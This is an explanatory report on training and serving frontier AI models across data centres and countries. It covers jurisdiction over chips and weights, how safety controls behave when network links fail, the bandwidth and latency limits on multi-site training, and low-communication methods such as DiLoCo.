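# Training and serving frontier AI models across data centres and national borders

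## What is distributed, and who controls each part

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Training one takes so many chips and so much electricity that some developers spread a single training run over several data centres. After training, they usually run copies at many sites to handle the load and be near users. The sites may be in different countries, and one company may own the hardware at a site while another runs it. Anyone who wants such a system to behave safely, or its developer to obey a rule, therefore has to know where each part is and who can act on it.

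### The parts of the system

Chips do the arithmetic for training and running a model. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, and a large AI data centre holds many thousands of them, connected by fast local cables. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights are data, so anyone who holds them can copy them, and anyone who also has enough chips can run the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that one Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Serving the public still takes data centres full of specialised chips, and the paper describes this need as a concrete point where governments can intervene.

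In pretraining, the first stage, the training program predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) in a forward pass. After every forward pass, it compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly in a backward pass. To spread this work, a developer gives each site a replica, which is a complete working copy of the weights, and its own share of the data. The sites then synchronise their replicas by exchanging their proposed changes and averaging them. Without synchronisation, the replicas would become different models.

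Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a reward function scores them, and the program then updates the weights. Kryś and colleagues report that the ratio of forward to backward passes can reach 1000 to 1, so the sites need to synchronise far less often. A site that only generates attempts can send back text and scores over an ordinary internet connection. It also needs to receive new weights from time to time, but reinforcement learning is still much easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

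Serving, or inference, means using the finished model to answer requests, and it requires only forward passes. Serving the largest models has historically required tightly coupled clusters of GPUs, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference. A company that serves from ten countries will therefore normally keep complete copies of the model in each. Networks such as Petals instead split the computation for a single request across machines in different places.

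### Distributed and decentralised training

Two quite different arrangements let a training run leave a single site, and writers often use the same word for both. Kryś and colleagues propose to keep them apart. Distributed training runs on physically distant pools of chips while one central entity coordinates the process. Decentralised training runs on hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Their grid sorts runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations:

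| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect |

OpenAI and Google have each trained a frontier model across several data centres, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 respectively. Neither company has published the distances between the sites, so these runs don't show that anyone has trained a frontier model across a national border.

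The decentralised cell is less clear-cut, because a run can still be centralised in its algorithm, where one server merges all the copies, or in its organisation, where somebody assigns tasks and monitors the machines. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote, so INTELLECT-1 only partly fits their own definition. "Little or no central coordination" therefore describes the existing cases more accurately than "no central coordination".

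The term "decentralized training" does not yet have a settled meaning. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes one company linking 23 sites in the eastern United States with its own fibre, which this report calls distributed training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* is about volunteers and startups pooling machines. It finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year, but that its developers are still unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. That forecast does not apply to the 23 linked sites, because a large company can build more hardware than volunteers and startups can gather.

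A state can give orders to the coordinator of a distributed run, which has a legal name and an address. A truly peer-to-peer run has no single point of control for a regulator to target, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses, drawing on Kryś and colleagues.

### Where is the model?

The question of who controls a frontier AI model can mean at least five things: where the chips are, who owns them, who operates them, who holds the weights, or whose law binds the developer. When a company trained and served its model in its own building in its own country, nobody needed to distinguish these. When training and serving cross borders, each can involve a different company or country.

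How often foreign companies operate a country's data centres is hard to measure. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious attempt, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the figures were 27% and 56%. These figures are rough because investment stands in for computing capacity and "operator" covers both firms that run the site and firms that sell cloud services from it. In addition, 53% of the projects have no identified operator, so the American share could be a good deal higher than 48%. Even at 48%, it is unsafe to assume that a data centre is subject only to the authority of the country where it is located.

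Three states can have a claim on the same system: the host state, where the chips are located; the home state, where the developer is based; and the market state, where people use the model. Richardson and colleagues set out the legal grounds for these claims. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, which gives the host state a claim and can give the market state one too. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, which gives a claim to the home state and to the state where the *operator* has its headquarters, which may be a different state. Whether a state can turn its claim into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

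Most countries have few of these roles open to them. Research on governing AI through computing power, including Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South*, starts from the states that host chips on their territory. Yet Oxford researchers found cloud regions with AI accelerators in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. In terms of the big public clouds, every other country is at best a market state that depends on foreign companies. CSET's *Securing the future of trusted semiconductor supply chains* warns that suppliers can put conditions on access, restrict it or revoke it.

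Suppose a developer in California rents chips in Abu Dhabi to serve customers in France and Germany, and also keeps a replica in Texas. The separation is useful in a case like this.

| Fact | In the invented case | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Abu Dhabi | The UAE can enter the site or cut its power |
| Who owns them | An Emirati company | The owner can decline to renew the lease |
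| Who operates them | A US cloud company | The US can give the operator orders about a site abroad |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, with replicas in Abu Dhabi and Texas | Closing the Abu Dhabi site leaves a working model in Texas |
| Whose law binds the developer | US law at home, European law for its sales in Europe, UAE law for its business there | One request from Paris can fall under three legal systems |

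If one row changes so that the Emirati owner also operates the chips, the US government loses its direct hold on the operator and has to work through the developer, even though nothing moves and no user notices. If the developer withdraws from Europe, the European claim mostly lapses, even though every chip stays where it was.

The case has a real counterpart in Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42, an Emirati AI company, as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that G42 pays for the buildings and says OpenAI and the American technology company Oracle will operate the data centre. The US government also has a form of control that none of the five facts covers. It authorised the export of Nvidia's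 AI chips to G42 in November 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). This control comes from where the chips originate, and the government could use it before any chips arrived.

### Three kinds of safety control

Some controls are in the weights. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and every copy of the weights keeps that behaviour. The Abu Dhabi and Texas replicas both refuse such requests without communicating with each other. A stolen copy would too, though its new holder could remove the refusals with further training.

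The safeguards on a served model include account bans, usage logs and classifiers that block requests. These are programs and records separate from the weights, so copying the weights does not copy them. The developer has to install the safeguards at every site and keep them current, and anyone who runs the weights elsewhere does so without them.

Legal and physical control over chips does not depend on the model. A court order to an operator, an export licence and a switch on the power supply still work when the model fails to refuse a dangerous request and no classifier is there to catch it. But these controls are imprecise. A government that cuts the power stops harmless requests as well as the dangerous one, and can do so only at sites within its reach. In the invented case, the UAE can shut down the Abu Dhabi site but not the one in Texas.

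Keeping safeguards the same everywhere takes constant messages between sites, and so does synchronisation in training. Both depend on the links.

### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the delay before a message arrives. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres one way and 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 (Leinen, 2006, *Propagation Delay*). Waiting for a reply doubles the delay. Travel time is the main cause of delay on long routes (Brodsky, 2025, *It's Time To Learn About Latency*), but equipment adds to it. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, cited in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, points to the fixed time needed to load and unload data at each connection along the way. Virginia and Abu Dhabi are more than 11,000 kilometres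 apart in a straight line, so a question and its answer need at least 110 milliseconds over ordinary fibre.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and spending more money can increase it. A small model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 160 gigabits. Epoch AI puts the upload speed of a typical home connection at about 60 megabits per second and the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA at 200 terabits per second. The home connection would take about 45 minutes to send the model. The cable could in principle send it in under a millisecond, though each bit would still take around 30 milliseconds to cross the ocean.

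### What happens when a link fails

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed a conjecture, now called the CAP theorem, about services that run on several servers. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, where a partition is a cut in the network. During a partition, a system must give up either agreement between its copies or continued service. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* states more precisely that, where communication can fail, no web service can both answer every request and always behave as if one central server had handled all reads and writes in order.

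Their proof is short, and an account ban illustrates it. Suppose the link between Virginia and Abu Dhabi fails, and a request from some account then reaches Abu Dhabi. Staff in Virginia may or may not have banned that account after the link failed. Abu Dhabi has received the same messages either way, so no program there can be right in both cases. It can answer and risk serving a banned user, or refuse and turn away legitimate users until the link returns. For a safeguard, engineers call the first choice failing open and the second failing closed.

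Brewer (2012), in *CAP Twelve Years Later*, called the theorem's frequent summary, "pick two of three", misleading. Partitions are rare, and *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) reports that many authors now prefer to say that a system can have both agreement and service as long as none occurs. A developer can also make different choices for different parts of one system, and might let the usage log fall behind during a partition but still refuse requests from accounts that it cannot check.

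Distance still matters because of the timeout. A program waiting for a reply from Virginia cannot be sure whether the link is dead or just slow, so at some point it has to stop waiting and either cancel the operation or go ahead. Brewer therefore treats a partition as a time limit on communication. With a shorter limit, a slow network forces this choice more often. Many companies give up perfect agreement over long distances just to be fast. At Facebook, as Brewer described it in 2012, distant users read from a nearby copy that might be out of date, but anyone who had just changed a page went to the master copy for 20 seconds. A ban list could also be kept on nearby copies, but a distant site could then briefly continue to serve somebody whom headquarters had just banned.

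Finished weights do not change between versions, so copies of the same version need no coordination. Gilbert and Lynch place such services outside the CAP theorem, giving the example of a server that returns π to 100 decimal places. Refusals trained into the weights therefore keep working when a network cut leaves the ban list out of date. During training, however, the weights change at every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, applies an analogue of the theorem to training and argues that conventional pretraining sacrifices continued operation to keep all copies in agreement.

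## Training in lockstep over dedicated fibre

In conventional pretraining, sites that share a run have to synchronise their replicas before every new step, more than a million times in a very large run. Whether they can do this over hundreds or thousands of kilometres depends on how long each synchronisation takes compared with the computation between synchronisations.

### One step of a shared run

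In data parallelism, each site has a replica of the model and its own share of the data. A batch is the training text that the program processes before each update to the weights. The coordinator splits the batch among the sites, ideally in proportion to their computing power so that they all finish together. Each site computes a local gradient from its share. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing which way and how strongly to change that weight. The sites combine their gradients into a weighted average, and each uses it to update its replica before the next batch starts.

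Suppose one site has processed 600 texts and another 400. For one of the model's weights, the first site's gradient is 0.2 and the second's is −0.1. The average over all 1,000 texts is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.08, and both sites use 0.08. A single site processing all the texts would have reached the same number, apart from rounding, so distance slows training in this scheme but doesn't make the model worse.

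When there are many sites, they can combine their gradients by forming a ring, which moves less data than having each site send its whole gradient to every other. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites and passes them to its neighbours, which add their own numbers and pass the sums on until every site has all the totals. If the pieces travel in both directions at once, this takes about as long as one trip around the ring, and each link carries roughly one full gradient each way.

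In lockstep training, one slow part leaves the rest of the GPUs idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that a single step can involve many millions of transfers, and calls such jobs a "failure amplifier" because one broken link can stall or crash the whole run.

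### What has to stay close together

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each site also has to divide its replica among many chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips split a single matrix multiplication and swap partial results within every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group.

In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta arranges these methods in its own training runs. Tensor parallelism stays inside one zone of a building, where the links are fastest. Pipelines run between zones, and only data parallelism runs between buildings. The main reason is that data parallelism uses the long link less often. It needs two exchanges per step, one for weights and one for gradients, and most of that traffic can travel while the chips are computing. A pipeline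 sends data across the link for every group of layers and every small portion of the batch, once forward and once back, which can mean hundreds of crossings per step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) sets out a design that follows the same logic, with every replica inside one zone or data centre.

For pipelines, this is common practice but not a requirement. The chip maker NVIDIA lists both pipelines and data parallelism as methods that suit long links. Li and colleagues compared the two on small test clusters where the link between the clusters could carry only a sixteenth of what the machines could send. For a conventional model with 17 billion weights, using data parallelism across the long link was 28% faster than using a pipeline. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", the pipeline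 was 49% faster than data parallelism when the model had 128 experts. Adding experts adds weights, which enlarges the gradient that data parallelism must exchange, but it doesn't change the size of the results that a pipeline passes on. If a developer ran a pipeline between two countries, neither site would need to hold a complete replica of the model during training.

### Ten gigawatts from 23 sites

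Epoch AI's example of 23 linked sites is a calculation for a hypothetical network. A training cluster might need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can supply. Epoch AI therefore picked 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each one. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the data centres.

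Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million of NVIDIA's GB200-generation GPUs. In 100 days, at 30% of their theoretical speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI considers using that compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters (weights) on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time available for each batch depends on the batch size. Bigger batches mean fewer synchronisations, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments and puts that limit at 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds per step. Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add at most 5% to this, or about a quarter of a second.

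Two delays have to fit into that quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and the switching equipment at 23 sites adds less than one more. The second delay is the time it takes to send the gradient, which is about 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per parameter (a petabit is a thousand terabits). A link of 6 petabits per second sends that in about 190 milliseconds. The delays total about 220 milliseconds, so a 100-day run would take less than five extra days even if the chips did nothing while they waited.

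The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres it connects. Their racks of chips would cost another $150 billion. Fibre for the whole ring accounts for roughly $290 million of the network's cost, at about $53,000 per kilometre to bury and $6,700 per kilometre to buy. Switches account for the other $120 million.

Epoch AI's conclusion depends most on batch size, and holds only if very large models can be trained effectively with batches of a billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the 10-gigawatt run had to use batches that small, each would take only 0.27 seconds to process (the report's own arithmetic), and a 0.22-second synchronisation would lengthen the run by about 80% unless it overlapped with the computing.

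The fibre also has to be dedicated. Epoch AI finds that sites linked by an ordinary business internet connection, with a speed of 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, could exchange a model's gradients in under a second only if the model had no more than 560 million parameters.

### One link across the Atlantic

Suppose one of the 23 sites is in Europe and connects to the others through a cable like MAREA, with a capacity of 200 terabits per second. Epoch AI mentions the cable only for comparison, so the figures in this part are this report's own calculations, based on Epoch AI's assumptions and the further assumption that the developer has the entire cable to itself.

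Crossing the ocean adds only tens of milliseconds of delay, but bandwidth is a bottleneck. Sending 1.15 petabits at 200 terabits per second takes about 5.8 seconds, longer than the 4.8 seconds of computing that precedes it. Faster links elsewhere in the ring don't help, because every site has to wait for the slowest link.

Overlapping the transfer with computation would recover part of this time. The backward pass works from the model's last layer to its first, so a site can send the last layer's gradient while still computing the earlier ones. It can't send gradients during the forward pass because none exist yet. The forward pass takes roughly a third of the computing time, or 1.6 seconds, and a transfer that starts right afterwards ends 7.4 seconds into the step.

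| | All links at 6 petabits per second | One link at 200 terabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per batch | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Sending the gradient | 0.19 s | 5.8 s |
| Length of run, no overlap | About 105 days | About 220 days |
| Length of run, overlap with the whole backward pass | About 100 days | About 155 days |
| Length of run, transfer completely hidden | 100 days | 120 days |

The 155-day estimate is optimistic because a site normally works through its share of the batch in many small portions, adding up the gradients as it goes, and can start sending the totals only during the last portion. Overlap cannot reduce the time below 120 days, because at that point the cable is always in use.

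A developer that still wanted to do this run could lease about 30 such cables or send fewer bits per parameter. Sending 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the transfer time to 2.9 seconds, but might make the training worse. The developer could also synchronise less often, as DiLoCo and related methods do.

Although the cable is too slow for this model, it is fast enough for some others. The largest model whose training Epoch AI knew in detail, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion parameters, and its gradient would cross the same cable in 0.16 seconds. A lockstep run across the Atlantic at roughly today's scale therefore looks physically possible, if expensive, provided each batch takes several seconds to compute.

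### What developers have measured

In a published comparison, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The two-site run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run. Useful arithmetic ran at 49% of the chips' theoretical speed, down from 51% at the single site.

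A round trip between the two sites took 21 milliseconds. That is about twice what 1,000 kilometres of fibre requires, so the cable probably takes a roundabout route or the equipment adds considerable delay. NVIDIA coped with the delay by synchronising in three stages. Each site first added up its own gradients, the two sites exchanged the totals, and each then distributed the result among its own chips. The software also split the totals into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

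This is good evidence that 1,000 kilometres need not slow training much, but it comes from a company that sells both the chips and the software. The test was also small by current standards. NVIDIA's account does not include the link's bandwidth, so it is hard to estimate what the same method would need at 100,000 GPUs.

Meta trains at that scale, but over shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since it pretrained Llama 4. About 11% of the traffic passes between buildings. 99% of messages between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. The distances between the buildings are at the short end of a range that starts at tens of kilometres.

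Li and colleagues simulated longer links. With data parallelism between buildings, raising the link delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond (about 200 kilometres of fibre) made each step 7% longer. When the simulated network also lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay made each step 30% longer. A sender can detect a lost packet only after a round trip, and under the usual protocol it then resends that packet and everything that came after it.

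Packet loss may be the weakest part of Epoch AI's calculation, which assumes very clean fibre and a protocol that resends only what was lost. Under those assumptions, each synchronisation needs about one resend, which adds a millisecond. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as those inside its buildings. Better protocols can recover part of that loss, and Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data on links longer than about 20 kilometres.

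Meta's simulation shows a bigger slowdown at 1 millisecond than NVIDIA measured at 21. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably comes from how often messages have to cross the long link. In one of Meta's simulated layouts, 1,024 GPUs in different buildings formed a single ring, and the delay on the long link dominated the communication time. NVIDIA's sites added up their own gradients first and exchanged only the totals. Epoch AI also assumes that each site adds up its own gradients first, so a developer would have to organise the traffic that way to get close to Epoch AI's figure of 220 milliseconds.

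Google has trained frontier models across several data centres since its first Gemini generation. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google combined groups of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in multiple data centres and ran data parallelism between the groups. Goodput in the largest run reached 97%, up from 85%. For Gemini 2.5, Google again used synchronous data parallelism across several data centres, with groups of 8,960 newer chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failed several times an hour and that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time.

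*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the two results together, as 97% and 93%. The four-point drop doesn't measure how much distance slows training, because both runs spanned several data centres, the later run was larger, and goodput counts a step as useful even when a long link slows it. Google attributes about half of the lost time in the later run to rearranging the job around failures, and the other half to rare cases where that rearranging didn't work. The distances may also have been short. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, though it infers this from the likely size of the run.

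OpenAI has said less about GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in a discussion quoted in Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* that no single cluster had enough computing power: "We had to go to multicluster training". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* adds that the clusters were Microsoft's. There is no public figure for how much the split slowed training.

### Networks that companies are building

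Engineers call this kind of connection "scale-across", to distinguish it from the networks inside a rack or a data centre. Several companies have announced very large ones. They have mostly published figures for capacity, with very few for training.

Meta gives the most specific details about hardware. Its AI cluster Prometheus, in Ohio, consists of several data centre buildings, and Meta (2026) expects it to reach 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, well above the 6 that Epoch AI's example needs. A company that can install this much in Ohio could presumably install 6 petabits per second between states, although long routes also need amplifiers. Meta has avoided amplifiers so far. Its *10X Backbone* (2025) reports that the company looked for new sites as near as possible to existing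 ones, because delay hurts performance, and that the first links need none of the amplifier stations required beyond 150 kilometres. It also reports that a single connection between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the global network Meta had built over the previous ten years.

Microsoft is attempting longer distances. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and the Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. A dedicated wide area network, the AI WAN, links them to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* mentions more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year. Microsoft claims that the sites can work on one job and finish in weeks what used to take months, but it has published no measurements of a run across the two sites. Russinovich said of training across regions that "nobody's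 really run into that problem yet".

Microsoft says the Fairwater sites will support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, Microsoft said at its 2025 Build conference that the AI WAN could carry up to 400 terabits per second. By this report's calculation, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 4 seconds to send one gradient at that rate. Either the network has grown a great deal since then, or Microsoft doesn't intend to train such models by exchanging full gradients at every step.

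OpenAI runs its new network protocol on the Fairwater supercomputers and at its site in Abilene, Texas. The protocol spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and steers around a broken link within microseconds. OpenAI reports that it rebooted four major switches during one training run without coordinating with the people running the job. That result is for a network inside a site, and far fewer paths connect a pair of distant sites.

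Google makes the largest claim. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write that its Virgo network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre, and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. In *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, Koley and Singh (2026) promise "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the chips almost doubles the speed. Neither post gives results from a named training run or the distances between sites. Because of Gemini, Google has a stronger record of training across sites than its competitors, but its claim still goes far beyond what it has documented.

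Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, an article on a talk at the Supercomputing 2026 conference, describes scale-across connections as "(almost) here". It cites the familiar problems of delay, congestion, lost packets and time spent synchronising. That description seems fair for late 2026. The largest developers routinely train in lockstep across nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has shown it between two distant cities with a few thousand chips. But no company has published measurements of a frontier-scale run over hundreds of kilometres, or of any lockstep run across a national border.

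### Why developers still prefer one campus

Epoch AI thinks companies will choose a single large campus whenever they can get one. Every long link adds a point of failure, and spreading training across sites makes it more complicated to save checkpoints, schedule work and synchronise. A company that builds in many places also has to deal with different permitting rules, find skilled workers in each place, and get further permits for the fibre between them. A single campus can use any training method that works across distant sites, but if researchers discover a better method that needs much more communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites may be unable to use it.

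The case for spreading training across sites is almost entirely about electricity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American power plants could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if those data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, but this spare power is scattered over many places. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts at one site take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Koley and Singh give the same reason from Google's perspective, saying that moving data is far easier than moving power.

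Epoch AI expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they turned to distant ones, and to prefer a network of sites only above about 10 gigawatts. Companies have started building networks before reaching that scale. Meta found that its plans had outgrown its existing campuses and the adjacent land while Prometheus was still a 1-gigawatt project. But it looked for the nearest suitable land, as one would expect from Epoch AI's reasoning.

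A developer has little reason to put half of a lockstep run in another country. The United States still has unused power in many places, and crossing a border adds a second set of permits and a second government, either of which could stop the run. A foreign site becomes attractive mainly if it offers power or money that the developer can't get at home. Even then, the site would need a very large data centre and a lot of new fibre, both of which are hard to hide from a regulator.

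## Training with infrequent synchronisation

Lockstep training over long distances needs a lot of fibre because the sites exchange a full gradient after every batch. The sites can instead train separately for dozens or hundreds of steps and then combine their results. Their replicas diverge between exchanges, so the final model differs from the one a single site would have produced. This method saves bandwidth and idle time but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

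### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method of this type, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. DiLoCo applied a much older idea, averaging copies of a model that have trained separately, to the pretraining of language models. Federated learning, for instance, uses this averaging to train a model on data that has to stay on people's devices.

All the sites start from the same weights, θ. Each site trains its replica on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the shared ones, and the sites average these differences:

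Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Here M is the number of sites and θ₁ is the set of weights that site 1 has reached after its H steps. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, applies Δ to the shared weights, and every site continues from the result:

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Δ has one number per weight and is used as a gradient would be in an ordinary step, so researchers call it the outer gradient. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function. The case for DiLoCo therefore rests more on experiments than on theory.

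The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ, which sets every weight to the average of the sites' values. Google found that the model is much better with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites bring it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so Δ is 0.07 and plain averaging gives 0.93. With a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, two usual settings for DiLoCo, the weight moves by 0.093 instead, to 0.907. If the next round also produces an average difference of 0.07, the weight moves by 0.133, because both rounds pushed it in the same direction.

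With H = 100, the sites synchronise a hundredth as often as in lockstep training. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments ran for up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of quality.

### Hiding the transfer

For a model with 70 billion weights, one copy of the weights or the gradient is 1.12 terabits at 16 bits per weight. A site with a connection of 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), far less than the dedicated networks of the big cloud companies, would take 224 seconds to send that copy one way. If a training step takes 10 seconds, lockstep training is impractical because the chips would wait at least 224 seconds after each step and be busy only about 4% of the time.

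With an exchange after every 100 steps, the chips compute for 1,000 seconds between transfers. Even if they stop for the 224-second transfer, they are busy 82% of the time. If they can keep computing during the transfer, they lose no time, because sending the data and receiving the average take 224 seconds each and both fit into the 1,000 seconds.

The original DiLoCo does not allow this, because no site can begin the next round until it has the new shared weights. It also reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, since the whole model crosses the link at once. To limit waiting to 50 seconds per round, the developer in this example would need a 22.4 Gbps link, which would be idle for the other 1,000 seconds.

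Google's next version, Streaming DiLoCo (2025), deals with both problems. It divides the weights into fragments and synchronises each at a different step. With 20 fragments, the site in the example sends 3.5 billion weights every five steps, which takes 11.2 seconds. The site keeps training during the transfer and merges the average into its own weights a few steps later. The traffic is now a steady 1.12 Gbps. Sending 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would cut it to 0.28 Gbps. In a later Google test with a model of 2 billion weights, this compression raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%.

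The overlap makes the update slightly out of date, or stale, because the site's own weights have changed by the time the average arrives. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Streaming DiLoCo* reported negligible harm for delays of up to five steps, which limits how slow a link can be.

Infrequent synchronisation could also make the transatlantic cable fast enough for training the hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights. When the sites synchronised after every step, each gradient took 5.8 seconds to cross the cable, longer than the 4.8 seconds needed to compute a batch. If they exchanged updates every 100 steps instead, they would have 480 seconds for each transfer and would use an average of 2.4 terabits per second, about 1% of the cable's capacity. Nobody has tested DiLoCo on a model close to that size, but if it works at that scale, bandwidth would no longer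 be a reason to keep a training run within one country.

### Letting each site run at its own pace

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every site to be at the same step, so one broken or slow site holds up all the others. Google removed this requirement in Decoupled DiLoCo, which it published in April 2026.

Each site, or each large group of chips within a site, runs a program called a learner. A learner has a complete replica of the model and its own data, and it trains without waiting for any other program. After each step it sends a short message to a central program, the syncer, with the number of steps it has taken and the amount of text it has processed since its last update. The syncer keeps the official version of the weights. When a fragment is due for synchronisation, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported, averages their changes, applies the outer optimiser and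 sends the new fragment to all the learners. Each learner overwrites its own version when the new fragment arrives and continues training. The syncer's arithmetic is simple enough to run on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

The developer has to decide how many learners the syncer should wait for. This number is the quorum, K. If K equals the number of learners, the slowest one delays every update. If K is 1, nobody waits, but the syncer may often act on the work of a single learner. Google's answer is to set K to 1 and add a grace window. Because each exchange runs in the background over a fixed number of steps, τ, there is usually some time left over:

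slack = τ × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

With 10-second steps and τ = 2, the exchange has 20 seconds to finish. If reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds and synchronising takes 9, the slack is 8 seconds, and the syncer can use part of that time to wait for more learners without slowing the run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test of this choice. Google trained a model of 2 billion weights with eight learners on two generations of its own chips. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google artificially added further speed differences.

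| Rule for the syncer | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the model was clearly worse, especially on images. Even a goodput of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee a good model, because the syncer can combine the chips' work badly while all of them are busy.

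The syncer also has to decide how much each learner's changes count. It gives each learner the weight

tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

where both numbers run from the learner's last update. Suppose a healthy learner takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. Its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A slow learner that manages only 12 such steps gets 12 × 1 = 12, half as much. A learner that has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens has also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6. The formula discounts small batches more heavily than slowness, because gradients from small batches are noisier.

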